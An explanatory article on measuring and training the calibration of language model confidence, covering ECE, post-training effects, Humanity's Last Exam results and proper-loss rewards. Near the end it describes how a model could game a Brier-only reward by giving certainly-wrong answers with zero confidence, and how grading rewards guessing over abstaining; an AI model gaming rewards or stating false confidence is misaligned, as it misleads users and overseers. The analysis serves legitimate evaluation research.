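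Averaging over tokens separates the two quantities further. If an end marker counts as a token, "Paris" might have two tokens and a loss of 0.46 per token. The full sentence might have seven tokens and a total loss of $-\ln0.2=1.609$, or 0.23 per token. The longer reply has the lower loss per token, although the model gave it half the probability of "Paris".

### Three sources of confidence

Researchers usually take a language model's confidence from one of three places:

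- In a multiple-choice test, the probability of the token for each answer letter.
- For questions with free answers, the share of repeated answers that agree with the most common one.
- A number that the model writes next to its answer, such as "90%".

The same language model can have very different expected calibration errors (ECE) depending on how its answers and confidence are obtained. Suppose a model has to choose a letter immediately on a multiple-choice test. It gives its top letter a probability of 0.72 every time and is right on 70 percent of the questions, so its ECE is 0.02. Now suppose it reasons first and answers each question 50 times. The most common answer always has a share of 0.80 and is right on 95 percent of the questions. If that share is used as the confidence, the ECE is 0.15 and the model is underconfident. A single one of these answers is right about 76 percent of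 the time, so if the model writes "95%" next to each, the ECE is 0.19 and the model is overconfident.

The accuracy changes too, because the three procedures produce different answers. Some papers use more than one definition. *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026) reports confidence ECE and classwise ECE for multiple-choice questions and a "semantic ECE" for free-form answers.

### Letter probabilities before and after post-training

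The first extensive evidence came from Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) at the AI company Anthropic. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, they tested base models with 0.8 to 52 billion parameters on several sets of multiple-choice questions. The largest models were well calibrated when the prompt labelled the options with letters. Calibration improved with model size and with a few worked examples in the prompt, but it did not noticeably correlate with accuracy across tasks.

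The question format strongly affected the results. Without a list of options, a model has to divide its probability between different phrasings of the same answer, such as "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president". Replacing the last option with "none of the above" made both accuracy and calibration much worse, because the models chose that option too rarely.

Kadavath and colleagues also trained models to predict, before trying a question, whether they could answer it. They trained one version only on trivia, where it had an AUC of 0.864 and a Brier score of 0.151. On arithmetic, its AUC was higher, at 0.928, but its Brier score was worse, at 0.194. It separated the questions the model could answer from those it couldn't, but its probabilities were inaccurate. On a story-completion task, its Brier score was 0.431, worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by always predicting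 one half. Training on that task as well lowered the score to 0.108.

Companies usually post-train a base model before releasing it as a chatbot, often by reinforcement learning, which rewards replies that people or automatic checks rate highly. In OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), post-training raised the model's ECE from 0.007 to 0.074 on a subset of MMLU, a test with four options per question.

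Those two figures are not directly comparable with most others, because OpenAI's plots bin the probabilities of all four letters instead of only the highest. Suppose a model always gives 0.97 to one letter and 0.01 to each of the others, and is right 85 percent of the time. Its confidence is off by 0.12. Each of the other letters is right 5 percent of the time, a gap of 0.04. Averaged over all four letters, the ECE is

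$$\tfrac14\times0.12+\tfrac34\times0.04=0.06,$$

half the value for confidence alone. The tenfold rise within GPT-4 is still good evidence, since OpenAI measured both versions in the same way on the same questions.

Post-training does not always destroy the information in the probabilities. Kadavath and colleagues found that a single temperature of 2.5 largely corrected a post-trained model's calibration on three tests. In *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023), answers that GPT-4 gave an average probability of 0.96 were right 93 percent of the time, compared with 55 percent for GPT-3.5 at a similar probability.

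*Rational Tuning of LLM Cascades via Probabilistic Modeling* (2025) found that GPT-4o mini gave a probability of exactly 1 on 45.7 percent of MMLU questions, and GPT-4o on 22.7 percent. Temperature scaling cannot lower a probability of exactly 1, and no recalibration can show which of those answers are more likely to be wrong.

### When calibration over meanings arises

Training on tokens does not obviously lead to calibrated answers. Nakkiran and colleagues explain why it often does. Suppose a model gives its favourite answer a probability of 0.7 on a group of questions, but that answer is right only 60 percent of the time. Multiplying the probability of every phrasing of that answer by 6/7, and of every other reply by 4/3, would lower the expected log-loss by

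$$\mathrm{KL}(0.6\,\|\,0.7)=0.023$$

per question. The phrasing part of the loss would not change. If training had found every improvement of this kind, the model would be calibrated.

A model is perfectly calibrated over meanings exactly when no adjustment based on its confidence in its most probable answer lowers the log-loss of its replies. This equivalence has been proved, and it extends the earlier result about classifiers that no recalibration can improve. The rest of the explanation is a conjecture with partial proofs. A model produces one token at a time, so it has to begin the adjustment at the first token. It can do that only if it can already estimate how likely it is to end up with each answer.

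The conjecture predicts that base models will be calibrated when they answer directly. It makes no such prediction for models post-trained on something other than a proper loss, or for models that write out their reasoning before answering and can't predict what answer it will lead to.

Nakkiran and colleagues measured calibration in more than 650 evaluations, using two sets of mathematical problems and two of factual questions. The models came from four families and had 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The researchers drew 50 replies to each question, grouped them by meaning and computed SmoothECE. Nearly all the base models that answered directly were well calibrated, whatever their size. Many post-trained models were not, and most of these were overconfident.

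The comparison that best isolates the effect of the training method is between Mistral 7B and two models derived from it. Mistral 7B and a version trained on example replies with log-loss were better calibrated than a version also trained with direct preference optimisation, which learns from pairs of better and worse replies and does not use a proper loss.

Written reasoning made base models underconfident on the mathematical problems. On grade-school problems, the most common answer was almost always right, but many of the 50 attempts ended in a different answer, so its share was well below 1. A user can therefore trust the most common answer more than its share suggests.

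The most direct test of the conjecture was to train a small add-on to predict a model's distribution of answers from the question alone. Models whose distributions were easy to predict were also better calibrated. The test covered one model family and one set of problems, so it is weaker evidence than the overall pattern.

The explanation also fits the overconfidence of many image networks, because their developers often kept training while test log-loss rose. Developers of language models stop before it rises.

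### Humanity's Last Exam

Stated confidence is the easiest kind to collect, because it needs neither token probabilities nor repeated answers. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) uses it in a test of 2,500 very difficult academic questions. Each model is prompted for an explanation, an answer and a confidence between 0 and 100 percent. Another language model then compares the answer with the official one.

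The exam reports accuracy beside the root-mean-square (RMS) calibration error. With the same notation as for binned ECE,

$$\text{RMS error}=\sqrt{\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{n_m}{n}\,(a_m-c_m)^2}.$$

*TCSAlgBench* (2026), a test of proofs in theoretical computer science, uses the same formula. Squaring the gaps between confidence and accuracy gives large gaps more weight. If half the cases have a gap of 0.2 and the others have none, the ECE is 0.10 and the RMS error is 0.14.

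The next table compares each model's calibration error with its error rate, which the published results do not do. A model that always stated 100 percent confidence would have all its answers in a single bin, so its calibration error would equal its error rate. The first eight rows are the models that Phan and colleagues tested for the exam's launch. The last two come from *HLE-Verified* (2026), which checked the exam's questions and corrected faulty ones.

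| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error | Error if always 100% confident |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.7% | 89% | 97.3% |
| Grok 2 | 3.0% | 87% | 97.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4.1% | 84% | 95.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 4.6% | 88% | 95.4% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 6.6% | 82% | 93.4% |
| o1 | 8.0% | 83% | 92.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (text questions only) | 8.5% | 73% | 91.5% |
| o3-mini (text questions only) | 13.4% | 80% | 86.6% |
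| Gemini 3 Pro, original questions | 40.4% | 56% | 59.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, corrected questions | 48.2% | 49% | 51.8% |

The calibration error fell from 83 percent for o1 to 56 percent for Gemini 3 Pro. If both models had given the same answers but always claimed certainty, it would have fallen by even more, from 92 to 60 percent. Gemini 3 Pro's confidence was hardly more informative about its mistakes than a constant "100%" would have been. By the same arithmetic, a model with 75 percent accuracy that always claimed certainty would have a calibration error of 25 percent.

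The launch figures also exaggerate how overconfident the models were in general. Contributors could submit a question only if leading models, including GPT-4o and o1, had failed it, with some allowance for lucky guesses on multiple-choice questions. If a perfectly calibrated model has a confidence of 0.8 on 1,000 questions and the organisers keep only the 200 it got wrong, it will look badly overconfident on those. Filtering can't be the whole explanation, because Grok 2 and DeepSeek-R1 also had high calibration errors and were not used to filter questions. But models tend to find the same questions hard, so the filtering may have raised the errors of those two models as well.

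Two details of the grading also raise the calibration error. The grading model records 100 percent confidence when a reply states none, and a faulty official answer causes a confident right answer to be marked wrong. On the questions that *HLE-Verified* revised, Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy rose from 19 to 49 percent and its calibration error fell from 74 to 45 percent.

Recent models can be much better calibrated on ordinary tasks. *Calibrated Decisions at Scale* (2026) used two leading general models and a specialised one to extract facts from police reports of road crashes, and compared their answers with human labels on 2,465 items. One of the general models had a calibration error of 0.003, too small to distinguish from perfect calibration with so few cases. The other two systems had errors of 0.023 and 0.028. The exam's results therefore describe a model's confidence only on questions near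 the limit of its knowledge.

### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

A calibrated model can still produce many falsehoods. If a base model has no information about someone's birthday, it may give each of the 365 dates a probability of 0.3 percent. Those probabilities are perfectly calibrated, but almost any date the model writes will be wrong. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) generalise this example to facts with no pattern behind them. They prove that a calibrated base model's error rate on such facts is at least roughly the share that appear only once in its training data.

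Post-training could teach the model to write "I don't know" instead. Kalai and colleagues argue that common tests discourage this. If a right answer scores 1 and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" score 0, then a guess with probability $p$ of being right has an expected score of $p$, so guessing is never worse than abstaining, however small $p$ is. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined used this kind of grading.

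Their proposal is to state a confidence target $t$ in each question's instructions and to deduct $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer. The expected score of answering becomes

$$p-(1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}=\frac{p-t}{1-t},$$

which is positive only when $p$ is above $t$. This is the threshold rule for referring a case to a person, with "I don't know" as the referral. The penalty is 1 for $t=0.5$, 3 for $t=0.75$ and 9 for $t=0.9$. (The paper prints 2 for $t=0.75$, but a penalty of 2 would set the threshold at two thirds.)

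Two hypothetical models can each reliably answer 60 of 100 questions and have a 20 percent chance of guessing each of the others correctly. The first guesses on the other 40 and, on average, gets 68 of the 100 right and 32 wrong. The second abstains on the 40 questions it can't reliably answer.

| Grading | Always guesses | Abstains when unsure |
|---|---|---|
| Right or wrong | 68 | 60 |
| Target of 0.1 | 64.4 | 60 |
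| Target of 0.5 | 36 | 60 |
| Target of 0.75 | −28 | 60 |

With a target of 0.1, a model with a 20 percent chance of being right still does better to guess, which suits a user who finds that chance worth taking. Kalai and colleagues call a model behaviourally calibrated if, at every target, it answers exactly when its chance of being right exceeds the target. Testers can check this by comparing the model's accuracy and error rate at different targets, without asking it to state a probability.

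Kalai and colleagues concede that this grading's three categories are too few, since mistakes differ in seriousness and a long reply can contain several. The grading also ignores doubt that a model expresses by hedging or leaving out a detail. The best penalty would reflect the harm of a mistake, but that harm depends on the user, so any fixed target is somewhat arbitrary. And a single target shows only whether confidence is above it, so with $t=0.75$, confidences of 0.76 and 0.99 lead to the same behaviour.

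Faulty answer keys are a more practical problem, especially when the target is high. Phan and colleagues estimate that experts disagree with 15.4 percent of the exam's public answers. If all of those answers were wrong, a model that answered every question correctly would be marked right 84.6 percent of the time. With a target of 0.9, its expected score per question would be $0.846-0.154\times9=-0.54$, so it would score higher by abstaining on the whole exam.

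The argument also depends on how strongly benchmark scores influence training. The proof identifies the best strategy for getting a high score, but it doesn't measure how much of a real model's guessing comes from its developers wanting high scores.

### Training on proper losses of stated confidence

Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers normally uses the same right-or-wrong score as its reward. In 2025, Damani and others at MIT proposed adding a proper loss. As *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) sets out, the model writes a confidence $q$ with its answer, and the reward is

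$$R=y-(q-y)^2,$$

where $y$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the answer is right with probability $p$, the expected reward is

$$p-\left[(q-p)^2+p(1-p)\right]=p^2-(q-p)^2.$$

The best confidence is $q=p$, and the best answer is the one with the highest $p$. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) cites a theorem by Damani and others that both results hold for a class of proper losses.

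This reward is closely related to the penalties of Kalai and colleagues. Suppose a model answers whenever its confidence is above a target $t$. Then $R$ is the weighted average of its score under these penalties over all targets, with weight $2(1-t)$ on target $t$, just as the Brier score is a total of losses over thresholds.

The separate reward for correctness is essential because the model produces both the answer and the confidence. With the Brier score alone as the reward, it could give answers that are certain to be wrong, assign them zero confidence, and get a perfect Brier score, log-loss and ECE.

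Replacing the Brier score with log-loss would partly bring this problem back, even with the reward for correctness. A model that reports its true probability $p$ of being correct would have an expected reward of $p-H(p)$, where $H(p)$ is the entropy of a binary outcome with probability $p$. At $p=0.5$ this is −0.19, less than the 0 for a deliberate mistake with zero confidence, and it stays negative until $p$ reaches about 0.65. Giving log-loss less weight shrinks this range but never eliminates it, because the slope of $H(p)$ grows without bound as $p$ approaches 0.

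Some published rewards are not proper. *Thinking, Faithful and Stable* (2025) uses $(2y-1)(2q-1)$, which equals $1-2|y-q|$. As with any loss based on the absolute difference, a model maximizes its expected reward by rounding every confidence to 0 or 100 percent. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) points out the same fault in two other methods and works out which rewards encourage both accuracy and honest confidence.

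In theory, a proper reward creates no conflict between accuracy and calibration, but in practice there often is one. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) reports that training for both at once improves calibration but often reduces accuracy, which it attributes to entangling the two tasks. *RL-ARC* (2026), which also trains on the Brier score and uses confidence stated both during the reasoning and at the end, aims only to avoid a substantial loss of accuracy.

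The shape of the reward may contribute to the conflict. If a model's confidence equals its chance $p$ of being right, its expected reward is $p^2$. Raising that chance from 0.1 to 0.2 adds only 0.03, compared with 0.1 under right-or-wrong grading, while raising it from 0.8 to 0.9 adds 0.17. The reward therefore creates little incentive to improve on the hardest problems.

ECE can make such training look more successful than it is. If a model always states 100 percent confidence and its accuracy rises from 60 to 80 percent, its ECE halves from 0.4 to 0.2, although its confidence is still uninformative. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* warns of this and adds a "positive calibration error", which counts only the bins where confidence exceeds accuracy. This measure shows whether the remaining error is overconfidence, but it would also halve for this model.
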